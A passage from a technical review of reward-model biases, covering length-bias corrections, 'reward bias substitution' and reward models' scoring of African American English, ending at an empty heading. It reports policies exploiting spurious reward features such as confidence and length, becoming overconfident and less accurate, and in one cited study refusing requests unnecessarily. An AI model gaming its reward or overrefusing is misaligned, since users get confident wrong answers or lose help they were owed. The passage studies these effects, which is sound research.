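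Suppose a reward model subtracts 0.5 points for each unit of verbosity. A correct answer with a verbosity of 4 gets 3 points for its other features, so it scores 1. A wrong answer with a verbosity of 1 gets 2 points for its other features, so it scores 1.5 and ranks higher. The correction removes the verbosity penalty, so the scores become 3 and 2, and the correct answer ranks higher.

The next table shows how often the reward model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one in Fein and colleagues' mathematics test, before and after the correction.

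| Reward model | Concise correct, before and after | Verbose correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5%, 45.8% | 83.7%, 46.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2%, 81.9% | 56.2%, 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2%, 75.3% | 67.7%, 69.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9%, 84.5% | 71.0%, 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3%, 78.9% | 67.5%, 75.9% |

The correction closed most of the gap for three of the four newer models. Skywork-Llama-8B improved by only 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant. DeBERTa no longer preferred verbose solutions, but it then did slightly worse than chance.

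On RewardBench 2, average accuracy across the five models was 70.1% before the correction and 69.3% after. Fein and colleagues don't consider this a meaningful loss because it is within a margin of 5 points. That margin is generous, since only about 5 points separate the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard, but the average loss was just 0.8 points. The largest drops were 2.2 points for DeBERTa and 1.9 for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

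For open-ended requests, Fein and colleagues built new probes from AlpacaEval prompts, using the two longest and two shortest of 64 responses to each prompt. On other AlpacaEval prompts, correction reduced the average size of the within-prompt correlation between reward and length from 0.10 to 0.04. They then used the reward models to pick the best of 64 responses. After controlling for length, the corrected version's picks beat the original's for four of the five models. The exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B, whose corrected picks won 46.2% of the time. The probes compare long responses with short ones without holding content fixed, so correcting with them may also remove some of the reward for useful detail.

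On mathematics problems, picking the best of 64 responses with corrected rewards raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the other models changed by 0.2 points or less. Correcting a bias on constructed pairs therefore doesn't guarantee better selection among ordinary responses.

The method works best when a single direction captures the bias. To test whether one direction captured length, Fein and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish verbose from concise solutions by their activations, removed the direction it used, and trained another. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the second classifier did little better than chance. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, it still ranked a verbose solution above a concise one 77% of the time, so other directions also carried information about length. A similar correction for sycophancy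 failed. On multiple-choice math questions, it made AllenAI-Llama-8B less likely to accept a user's correct suggestion and more likely to accept an incorrect one.

### Holding individual neurons constant

Shinoda and colleagues' method, published in April 2026, changes activations throughout the network. They measure how strongly each neuron's activation correlates with response length across 500 examples from RewardBench. They then select the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations and replace their activations with the median values from the same examples. These neurons now have the same values for any two responses, so they can't favour either one. They do the same for paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks and words shared with the prompt.

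They chose the number of neurons by searching for the settings that worked best on the RewardBench sample. This gave 1.7% of the neurons in the 2-billion-parameter GRM and 0.085% of those in FsfairX. Most were in early layers, which suggests that the models detect such surface features there.

Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that the method avoids the trade-off they found with other corrections, which improved accuracy when the better response was shorter or plainer but reduced it when it wasn't. On RM-Bench, GRM's accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6% on hard comparisons and fell only from 86.7% to 86.2% on easy ones. But the method may avoid the trade-off mainly because it changes so little. FsfairX's accuracy on hard comparisons fell from 49.8% to 49.0%.

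Policies trained on the corrected rewards did somewhat better. After DPO on Llama 3 8B, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.5% to 41.9% with GRM and from 37.8% to 39.5% with FsfairX. Response length hardly changed with either model. When FsfairX labelled the training pairs, it chose the longer response 63.2% of the time before the correction and 63.4% after, so its gain can't have come from a weaker overall preference for length. GRM's figure fell from 54.9% to 51.7%. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because they changed far fewer neurons in FsfairX.

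Choosing neurons by their correlation with length may also select some that carry useful information about content and miss others that correlate more weakly but still contribute to the bias.

### Requirements and assumptions

The methods differ in what a developer needs to use them and in the assumptions that must hold for them to remove only bias.

| Method | Retrains the reward model? | What it needs | What it assumes |
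|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | No | Response lengths and a penalty suited to the model's reward scale | Every extra character earns the same undeserved bonus |
| Counterfactual pairs | Yes | A language model that can change length and content separately | Rewrites change only what they are meant to change |
| Two heads (ODIN) | Yes | Preference pairs and response lengths | Quality is uncorrelated with length |
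| Length weighted by prompt | Yes | Preference pairs for prompts that call for different lengths | The labels show correctly when length matters |
| Fitted length curve | Yes | Preference pairs and a small second network | One curve describes the bias on all prompts, and quality doesn't follow it |
| Local regression | No | At least a few hundred scored responses | Average quality doesn't depend on length, and the bias changes gradually with length |
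| Removing a direction | No | Access to last-layer activations, and matched verbose and concise responses | One direction carries most of the bias and little useful information |
| Holding neurons constant | No | Access to activations in all layers, and labelled pairs for choosing neurons | The neurons that track length carry the bias and little else |

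## Why correcting one bias can strengthen another

A reward model usually rewards several spurious features at once, and a length correction removes only one of them. *BiasReducer* (2026) notes that existing methods for editing a trained reward model apply a fixed correction to a bias the developer specified in advance. The other biases remain, and training may exploit them more. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

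Their main example is length and expressed confidence. Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 points for every 10 tokens and 0.3 points for sounding certain. A hedged answer of 60 tokens earns 0.6, and a confident answer of 20 tokens earns 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. If the starting model is equally likely to write either and β = 0.1, the optimal policy writes the confident answer 27% of the time. Removing the length bonus leaves the hedged answer with 0 and the confident one with 0.3, so the share of confident answers rises to 95%. The confidence bonus is the same size as before, but the length bonus no longer offsets it. If the model was hedging because it was unsure, users now usually get the same guess without the warning.

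The covariance formula from Shapira and colleagues gives the general rule. If length ℓ, confidence c and the reward follow a joint normal distribution, subtracting b · ℓ from the reward changes the optimal policy's average confidence by

−b · Cov(ℓ, c)/β,

where the covariance is over the starting model's responses. Removing a length bonus therefore raises confidence if the starting model's confident answers tend to be short, and lowers it if they tend to be long.

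Lamparth and colleagues collected evidence suggesting that confident answers are often short, because language models can hedge and elaborate more when they are unsure. Reward models favour confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that reward models score an otherwise identical response higher when it states higher numerical confidence. Fein and colleagues found that reward models can score a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one.

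### Possible outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the policy trained on the original reward with the policy trained on the corrected one. The classification depends on how true quality changed and whether the average level of any other spurious feature also changed.

| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
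|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

Overcorrection can occur because the correction is too strong, in which case a weaker one would improve quality, or because the feature carries useful information, in which case even a weak correction does harm. Developers can tell which cause applies by training policies with partial corrections of different strengths.

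The definition of bias substitution is broader than its name suggests because it includes decreases in other biases as well as increases. For example, a length correction that made a policy less sycophantic without changing quality would count as bias substitution, even though no bias had grown.

### What a fixed evaluation set can't show

Benchmarks such as RewardBench and RM-Bench score a reward model on a fixed set of prompts and responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score of this kind can reliably distinguish success, success with a side effect, bias substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the researcher knows the true quality of every response in the set.

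The proof constructs four cases with identical scores but different outcomes. A reward model adds up length, confidence and accuracy, each measured in standard deviations, while true quality depends only on accuracy. The correction removes length from the reward. The three features are uncorrelated in the evaluation set, but length correlates with the other two in the starting models' responses, to a different extent for each model. The table shows what the correction does to the optimal policy when β = 1.

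| Starting model | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| C | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful bias substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same reward model, correction and evaluation set, so their benchmark scores are the same. Only the starting model differs, and benchmarks of this kind don't include its responses. The argument works whether the correlation between length and the second feature is positive or negative. In the original proof, it is +0.5 for models B and C, so the second feature falls instead of rising.

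A fixed evaluation set can still help predict the quality of a policy. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise. They compared each reward model's accuracy on RewardBench with the quality of the resulting policy, as judged by the other reward models, and found a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO.

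The proof also requires the evaluation set to differ from the starting model's own responses. A developer who scores samples from the starting model can weight each one by exp(r/β) to estimate the optimal policy's averages without training that policy. The estimate becomes unreliable when the optimal policy assigns high probability to responses that the starting model rarely writes.

A second theorem shows that a developer can identify the outcome from the trained policies' own responses, by measuring the average true quality and the average level of every spurious feature under both policies. This follows almost directly from the definitions, which use the same quantities. The theorem also covers DPO, because it doesn't matter how the developer produced the two policies. It is difficult to apply in practice because it requires a good measure of true quality and a complete list of spurious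 features.

A correction can also change how widely the rewards spread, which tests that only compare rankings don't detect. In one of Lamparth and colleagues' numerical examples, removing a feature raises the root-mean-square reward from 1.12 to 1.41, because the feature had partly cancelled the others. Optimising this corrected reward is equivalent to scaling it back to its original size and lowering β by 21%, so the policy would move further from the starting model.

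### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues tested for bias substitution by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, with GRPO. The reward was the score from Skywork-Llama-8B minus λ points for every 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They trained four policies for 600 steps at each setting, each with a different random seed.

They then asked each policy 1,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset and had it state the probability that each answer was correct. They also tested each policy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and measured sycophancy by how often it abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it. The table gives averages with 95% confidence intervals.

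| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length, tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
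| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

The stronger penalty shortened responses by a sixth, but the policy became more confident and less accurate on trivia. Its stated confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy roughly unchanged, so the penalty caused the change. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the correction a success.

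The results are weaker evidence that training shifted from exploiting length to exploiting confidence. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 0.15, so the gap between them widened mostly because there were more wrong answers. The penalty could have harmed accuracy in some other way, with higher confidence as a side effect. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the reward depended more on confidence in the trained policies' responses. They also didn't count refusals, although they consider these an unlikely explanation.

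The penalty was also strong. At λ = 8, an extra 100 tokens lowered the score by 8 points, about three-quarters of the average gap between chosen and rejected responses for Skywork-Qwen-8B, a related model. At λ = 4, confidence and accuracy moved in the same directions as at λ = 8, but the changes were close to or within sampling error. The experiment used one small policy model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, so it shows that bias substitution can happen but not how common it is.

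Training could also have exploited features other than length and confidence. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026), Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy used a language model to propose and refine hypotheses about biases in the same reward model. They found that the reward model often favoured responses with redundant spacing or invented content. They compared versions of similar length, so a length correction wouldn't necessarily remove these preferences.

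The side effects of a length penalty may also vary between models. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, applied a penalty of the same form to three other language models during PPO. Quality still declined late in training, but the remaining problem was that policies were too cautious and refused requests unnecessarily. Miao and colleagues showed this through examples and didn't measure whether refusals were more common than in training without the penalty.

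### Re-testing score calibration

A length correction can also fail to correct length bias itself. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested Huang and colleagues' method, which subtracts the reward expected for a response's length, on five reward models that each picked the best of 64 responses. The correction nearly eliminated the pooled correlation between length and reward on AlpacaEval prompts. The next table shows the correlations within prompts and the quality of the selected responses. A win rate below 50% means that, controlling for length, the original reward model's picks were better than the corrected model's.

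| Reward model | AlpacaEval correlation, before and after | AlpacaEval win rate after correction | GSM8K correlation, before and after | GSM8K accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168, 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.297, 0.015 | 32.8%, 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061, −0.099 | 48.7% | 0.030, 0.146 | 71.5%, 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134, −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.022, 0.112 | 68.3%, 68.3% |
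| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065, −0.138 | 48.2% | −0.005, 0.134 | 71.9%, 71.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088, −0.228 | 51.2% | −0.024, 0.074 | 65.8%, 66.2% |

For the four newer models, the correction left a preference for shorter answers on AlpacaEval and for longer ones on GSM8K. Differences between prompts could explain both. If harder mathematics problems get longer solutions and lower rewards, the fitted curve slopes downward, and subtracting it gives longer solutions a bonus on every problem. On AlpacaEval, prompts that call for longer answers may instead get higher rewards, so subtracting the curve would penalize longer answers.

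The harm was mostly small. The largest loss was 3.6 points of GSM8K accuracy for AllenAI-Llama-8B, and every AlpacaEval win rate was within two points of 50%. Huang and colleagues found much larger improvements when they used corrected rewards to label pairs for DPO, with different reward models and stronger policies. Lamparth and colleagues also used the method's standard strength without tuning it to each reward model. Because they didn't measure other spurious features in the selected responses, the losses could come from either overcorrection or bias substitution.

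### What published corrections measured

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference-based training. None reported enough to show that a correction had worked without shifting training towards another bias.

Quality fell in at least one setting in five of the works. For two of these, the methods of Huang and colleagues and of Fein and colleagues, the evidence comes from the re-tests. Whether length-regularised DPO counts among the five depends on a disagreement about statistical significance. On the Reddit summaries with β = 0.05, regularisation lowered the win rate from about 56% to 45% or less. Park and colleagues described the difference as not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant.

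Another twelve studies reported that the correction improved the policy but didn't track enough other features to rule out a side effect. These include the original ODIN paper and the studies by Kim and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate or measure the correction's effect on policy quality.

The lack of evidence doesn't mean that these corrections failed, since a policy that wins more comparisons may be better overall even if it has become somewhat overconfident. But a single measure of quality can miss real harm, as MMLU did in the length-penalty experiment. None of the works measured how confident the trained policy's responses were, although a length penalty probably affects confidence by discouraging hedging.

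### Which features to track

Lamparth and colleagues recommend that developers test a correction by running best-of-N or a short training run with at least two starting models from different families. They should then compare responses with and without the correction on at least correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy. Developers should also report how much the correction changed the spread of rewards.

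Sycophancy is on the list partly because it is related to length. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were on average 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour endorsement, although the length-penalty experiment found no clear change in sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues also found no reliable relationship between length and the models' separate yes-or-no verdicts on the poster.

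Tracking averages can miss changes that cancel out. For example, a policy might become overconfident about medicine and underconfident about history while its average confidence stays the same. Lamparth and colleagues suggest treating a shift as zero if it is within sampling error, so small tests can also miss real changes. Testing three features, or correcting several biases at once, provides no assurance about the features left out.

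No published work appears to have tracked dialect or register (the formality of a response) after correcting another bias. In the surveyed works, researchers tracked only two untargeted features in trained policies' responses, length and refusals. Mire and colleagues tested reward models for dialect bias on fixed texts, without correcting for length. A length correction could affect dialect directly, because "she working" is one word shorter than "she is working". It could also affect dialect indirectly, through features such as formality that may be related to both length and dialect. To test for these effects, a developer would need to train policies with and without the correction and compare their responses to the same requests in AAE and SAE.

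## How reward models score African American English

Two studies have directly tested how reward models score African American English (AAE), and their results appear to conflict. Mire and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on texts reworded in AAE. The models picked the better response less often in AAE than in Standard American English (SAE), and scored AAE responses below SAE responses with the same content. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) tested ten newer models and found mostly small differences, some favouring SAE and some favouring AAE.

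Much of this disagreement arises because Mire and colleagues mainly changed the dialect of the response, whereas Yang's main test changed the dialect of the prompt and kept the response fixed. The conflict within Mire and colleagues' own results is more serious. Every reward model preferred SAE to rule-generated AAE, but when people had written the AAE text, more models preferred AAE than SAE.

### Rewording a benchmark in AAE

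Mire and colleagues began with the 2,985 items in RewardBench and removed those that contained code, because changing a program's keywords could break it. They then applied two sets of rules to the prompts and responses of the remaining 1,843 items.

The first set comes from *VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022) and has ten rules that mostly change grammar. For example, they drop "is" and the possessive "'s", and use "ain't" and negative concord. Three AAE speakers judged more than 2,500 sentence pairs and, by majority vote, accepted at least 91.4% of each rule's changes. The second set, PhonATe, respells words to suggest an AAE pronunciation, so "the" becomes "deh" and "order" becomes "orda".

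In one item, the prompt is "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" The better response refuses because a PIN "should only be known to the owner of the device", and the worse response is "1234". In AAE, the prompt becomes "What my partner iPhone PIN?" and the refusal includes "should only be known to deh owner of deh device", while "1234" stays the same. Matter-0.1-7B, one of the reward models, scored the refusal higher in SAE and "1234" higher in AAE.

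The rules make more changes to longer responses and may not change a very short one at all. Mire and colleagues published eight reversals like this one. In four of them, the worse response was a number or a short refusal that the rules had barely changed, so the reward model was comparing heavily altered text with almost unaltered text.

Mire and colleagues also used 2,365 pairs of human-written AAE and SAE texts. Groenwold, Ou and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation*, created 2,019 of them by paying crowdworkers to rewrite AAE tweets in SAE. Deas, Grieser and colleagues, in *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*, took the AAE texts for the other 346 from tweets, Reddit, hip-hop lyrics, interviews and focus groups, and four AAE speakers wrote the SAE versions. The pairs have no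 prompts and no better or worse response, so they can only be used to tell which dialect a reward model scores higher.

Twelve of the 17 models were conventional reward models that output a score. The other five were policies trained with DPO, and Mire and colleagues used their implicit rewards. The models ranged from about 2 billion to 20 billion parameters.

### Accuracy in each dialect

All 17 models were less accurate on the AAE version of RewardBench. Average accuracy fell from 78% to 74%. Individual drops ranged from 1 to 7 points and were statistically significant for 12 models. The most accurate model, InternLM2-20B, fell from 89% to 85%. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so arbitrary differences in reward between prompts can't explain these results.

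Mire and colleagues assume that the better response in each pair remains better after rewording, which is probably true of most pairs but not all. The rewording rules turned "I cannot fulfill that request" into "I cannot fulfill no request", which refuses every request instead of only the offensive one. In the division example, the correct answer became "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5", which a reader could misread as ending in 95.

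A fairly small share of damaged labels could produce the whole drop. If rewording made the two responses equally good in 14% of pairs and had no other effect, accuracy would fall from 78% to 74%. If it reversed which response was better, 7% of pairs would be enough. The speakers who checked the grammatical rules judged one change at a time, but a response of several sentences contains many. With a 91.4% acceptance rate and independent errors, only 41% of responses with ten changes would have no faulty ones. Most faulty changes wouldn't affect which response is better, though, so damaged labels probably account for only part of the drop.

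Unusual spelling could account for more of the accuracy loss on AAE text. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) added typos to RewardBench prompts and responses by changing, inserting or deleting one letter in 30% of the words. InternLM2-20B lost between 6 and 10 points of accuracy, depending on the kind of typo, compared with 4 points for the AAE version. Even paraphrasing the text in ordinary English lowered its accuracy by 8 points. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the two studies used different parts of RewardBench and changed different amounts of text. But a reward model can clearly lose 4 points without having a specific bias against AAE.

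Mire and colleagues didn't include a control version with as many nonstandard spellings as the AAE version but no features of AAE. Such a control would need to use the same reward models, because the effect of typos varies widely between models. When Wu and colleagues replaced letters with their neighbours on the keyboard, one reward model lost 17 points and another gained 6.

Some evidence also suggests that unfamiliar spelling does not fully explain the effects of AAE. Yang gave language models reasoning problems that AAE speakers had reworded, and average accuracy fell by 3.1 points. Random changes to the letters of the SAE problems lowered it by at most 1.2 points. The models were answering questions, not scoring responses, so this is only indirect evidence about reward models.

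People who write in AAE may care less about why accuracy falls than about how much it falls. Whether accuracy would fall by 4 points for them depends on how closely the reworded text resembles their own writing. The published examples include spellings such as "intuprite" for "interpret" and "tops" for "types", which suggests that the resemblance is limited.

### The same content in two dialects

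Accuracy compares a better response with a worse one in the same dialect. Mire and colleagues also compared each text's score with that of its counterpart in the other dialect, using Cohen's d, the average difference in score divided by the standard deviation. If this is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs, and those differences are roughly normally distributed, a d of 0.5 means the SAE text scores higher in 69% of pairs.

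In the next table, a positive d means SAE text scored higher. For replies to AAE prompts, Mire and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so they report these values as negative. The last three columns give the number of reward models with a significant preference for SAE, a significant preference for AAE, or neither.

| Texts compared | Prompt | Range of d | Median size of d | SAE | AAE | Neither |
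|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench responses | Not stated | 0.44 to 1.03 | 0.65 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| RewardBench responses | SAE for both | 0.39 to 0.96 | 0.62 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| RewardBench responses | AAE for both | 0.34 to 0.85 | 0.55 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Human-written pairs | Empty for both | −0.65 to 0.34 | 0.16 | 6 | 9 | 2 |

The preference for SAE is large and has no exceptions on reworded responses, but on human-written pairs the typical effect is a quarter of that size and its direction varies. FsfairX, one of the models from the length tests, has a d of 0.71 in the first row and 0.05 in the last.

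The kind of reward model explains some of the variation on human-written text. Four of the five DPO models preferred AAE on this text, and three of them had the strongest preferences for it in the study. Of the twelve conventional reward models, five preferred SAE, five preferred AAE and two showed no significant preference. A DPO model's implicit reward measures how much training changed the probability of a text. It's hard to know what that change represents here, because a tweet with an empty prompt looks nothing like a chatbot's answer.

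Mire and colleagues also used a classifier to estimate how closely each text resembles AAE and correlated the estimates with the rewards. A negative correlation means that texts more like AAE received lower rewards. (One sentence in the paper reverses this, but the caption of its results table is correct.) On RewardBench, 11 models had a significant negative correlation and five a positive one. On human-written text, nine had a negative correlation and eight a positive one.

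According to Mire and colleagues, the nine negative correlations partly reconcile the two sets of results. But the correlation compares texts that differ in subject, tone and profanity as well as dialect. For example, InternLM2-20B's correlation on human-written text was −0.19, which suggests a preference for SAE, yet on average it scored the AAE version of a text very slightly higher than the SAE version (d = −0.05). Comparing two versions of the same text controls better for these other differences, so that comparison deserves more weight.

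### How much the prompt's dialect matters

Comparisons in which both replies answer the same stated prompt best indicate what a policy would learn, because training also compares responses to the same prompt. When that prompt was in AAE, all 17 reward models still scored the SAE reply higher on average. At the median effect size (d = 0.55), the SAE reply would score higher in about 71% of pairs. Mire and colleagues conclude that reward models steer conversations towards SAE even when the user writes in AAE.

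Switching the prompt from SAE to AAE barely weakened the preference for SAE replies. The median d fell from 0.62 to 0.55, and for four of the five DPO models it didn't fall at all. The models therefore preferred SAE replies about equally whichever dialect the user wrote in, whereas a model that favoured dialect mirroring would prefer AAE replies to AAE prompts. This is consistent with the models penalising AAE, but also with them penalising misspelled or unnatural text in general, since the rules produced every AAE reply.

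Other language models respond more to the dialect of the preceding text. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested whether six models preferred SAE or AAE continuations of the same passage. After an AAE passage, most still preferred SAE, and Phi-4 chose it 59.9% of the time. But Gemma-3 chose the AAE continuation 63.4% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 chose each about half the time, whichever dialect the passage was in. None of these is a reward model, but because their results vary, newer reward models may not behave like the 17 that Mire and colleagues tested.

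### Scores compared across prompts

Yang's ten reward models ranged from 3 to 70 billion parameters and included Skywork-Llama-8B and Skywork-Qwen-8B, which Fein and colleagues used in their length tests. The main test used 1,200 problems in algorithms, logic, mathematics and planning, each in an SAE and an AAE version. Yang paired both versions with the same correct answer and calculated

Δr = r(SAE problem, answer) − r(AAE problem, answer).

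A positive Δr means that the answer scored higher after the SAE problem. Eight of the ten reward models had an average Δr that differed significantly from zero, positive for five and negative for three.

The direction of the difference also depended on the task. Across all ten models, the average difference was +0.43 for algorithms, +0.04 for mathematics, −0.08 for logic and −0.14 for planning, and was significant for every task except mathematics. Cohen's d was at most 0.25 for any task, but some individual models showed larger differences. The reported t-statistics imply a d of about 0.42 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, in favour of SAE, and about 0.31 for an 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), in favour of AAE. A second Ai2 model of the same size, built on a version of Llama without instruction tuning, favoured SAE.

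Yang describes these preferences as incoherent and argues that a reward model that scored only meaning would have an average Δr of zero. But the two scores in each comparison belong to different prompts, so their difference includes an offset that training never determines. Invented scores for SAE and AAE replies to two versions of a question can illustrate this.

| Prompt | SAE reply | AAE reply |
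|---|---|---|
| SAE version | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| AAE version | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The SAE reply scores higher on both prompts, by 0.6 and 0.5, so training would push the policy towards SAE whichever dialect the user writes in. Yang's method would compare the two scores in one column. For the SAE reply, Δr is 2.0 − 3.0 = −1.0, which looks like a preference for AAE. Subtracting 2 from both scores in the bottom row would turn Δr into +1.0 without changing the optimal policy.

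An average Δr that changes sign between tasks may therefore reflect only these arbitrary offsets. It could still matter to a developer who selects training examples with a fixed score cut-off, because the cut-off would remove more examples in one dialect than in the other. The average Δr doesn't show which responses a policy would learn to give.

Adding a wrong answer to each problem would solve this. The quantity

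[r(SAE problem, right) − r(SAE problem, wrong)] − [r(AAE problem, right) − r(AAE problem, wrong)]

doesn't depend on the offsets, because each pair of brackets contains two scores for the same prompt. If it were positive, the reward model would separate right from wrong answers less clearly when the problem was in AAE. Mire and colleagues' accuracy test makes a similar comparison using rankings, although it changes the dialect of the responses too.

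The same uncertainty affects the first row of the earlier table, which compares RewardBench responses with no stated prompt. For 15 of the 17 models, d is larger in this row than with either shared prompt, and for the other two it equals the result with an SAE prompt. This pattern would make sense if Mire and colleagues had compared whole exchanges, with prompt and response both in SAE or both in AAE, because the offset would then add to the difference. The rows with a shared prompt avoid this problem and still show a preference for SAE in every model.

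### Words without context

Yang's second reward test did use a shared prompt, "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?", and each reward model scored single words or word fragments as the answer. Yang compared those found only in AAE texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", with those found only in the SAE versions, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The texts came from the reasoning problems, Groenwold and colleagues' tweets, and *Multi-VALUE* (2022), a broader set of rules covering several English dialects. Speakers of those dialects had checked the rules, but only one of the checkers spoke urban AAE.

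Nine of the ten reward models gave the AAE fragments higher average scores, and the average d was 0.24 in favour of AAE. The exception, QRM-Llama-8B, scored the SAE fragments slightly higher on average. Yang concludes that reward models don't simply penalise the words that mark a text as AAE, and that any penalty depends on context.

The result is weak evidence about dialect because the words aren't matched in meaning. "Calculate" is on the SAE list because it appears in mathematics problems, and it's a strange answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. A reward model could reasonably score "lil" higher even if it had no bias about AAE. The test produced about 590,000 scores for AAE and the corresponding SAE fragments, but these are far from independent because all ten models scored the same lists. Matched pairs such as "little" and "lil" would be more informative, though they still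 couldn't show how a model scores a complete reply.

Yang didn't test how the newer models score SAE and AAE replies to the same prompt, so neither of Yang's tests contradicts Mire and colleagues' finding that reward models prefer the SAE replies. Whether the newer models share that preference is still unknown.

### Rule-made text and natural text

The disagreement between reworded and human-written text is harder to resolve. The offset can't explain it, because both the human-written pairs and the replies to AAE prompts have a shared prompt. The two kinds of text differ in several other ways, and some of these differences affect the scores in opposite directions.

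The reworded text isn't much like AAE, at least according to the classifier that Mire and colleagues used. The classifier gave the better responses in RewardBench an average AAE probability of 6% before rewording and 10% after. The human-written AAE texts averaged 39%, and even their SAE versions averaged 19%. The classifier learned from tweets, so informal vocabulary probably raises its estimates. Still, the reward models reacted more strongly to the reworded text than to the human-written AAE texts, even though the latter resemble AAE more. This suggests that the strange spellings, rather than AAE itself, caused part of the models' preference for SAE on RewardBench.

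The comparison also depends on which text is the original. In RewardBench, the SAE response is the original, and a program altered it to make the AAE version. In the human-written pairs, the AAE text is the original, and a person translated it into SAE. If reward models prefer originals to rewrites, their preference for SAE will appear larger than it is on RewardBench and smaller than it is on the human-written pairs.

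The SAE tweets seem to have been somewhat unnatural. Groenwold and colleagues showed people the last five words of both versions of each tweet and asked which was more likely written by a machine. The participants chose the SAE translation 48% of the time and the AAE original 31% of the time, although a person had written both. Crowdworkers had translated those five words separately from the rest of the tweet, which may have made the translations stilted.

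Profanity and slurs work in the other direction. Groenwold and colleagues told the crowdworkers to translate the n-word but keep other explicit language, so some AAE tweets contain a word that their SAE versions lack. In Deas and colleagues' data, the AAE texts averaged 0.33 offensive words and the SAE versions 0.25, based on a word list. A reward model trained to discourage offensive language could score the AAE texts lower for that reason alone. That penalty wouldn't be a reaction to grammar or pronunciation, though it might still be unfair, because such words can carry a different meaning in AAE.

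Some of the human-written pairs also differ in meaning. AAE speakers who checked 156 of Groenwold and colleagues' pairs judged that 90% had the same intent. Yang instead computed the similarity between numerical representations of the two texts, which was 0.92, compared with an average of 0.41 for unrelated texts. Tweets with random letters inserted scored higher, at 0.95, so the measure partly reflects how much the wording changed. It could easily miss a small change that matters, such as from "that request" to "no request".

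### Differences in length

Length bias could affect the dialect tests, because AAE and SAE versions of a text often differ in length. The AAE tweets average about 21 words and their SAE versions about 22. Yang found that tokenizers, which split text into tokens, produce about 0.07 more tokens per word for the AAE tweets. If the SAE versions average 1.3 tokens per word, both versions have about 29 tokens, so length is unlikely to explain the results on human-written pairs.

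Mire and colleagues don't report the lengths of the reworded RewardBench responses. Dropping "is" shortens a sentence by a word, but respelling can split a familiar word into several tokens. Either change might affect the score from a conventional reward model that favours longer text, and extra tokens could also raise or lower a DPO model's implicit reward. Both effects are probably small compared with a d of 0.55. An analysis that included the difference in length, as the regressions used for length bias do, would take little work and show how much length contributes to the difference in scores.

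### Designing a better paired-dialect test

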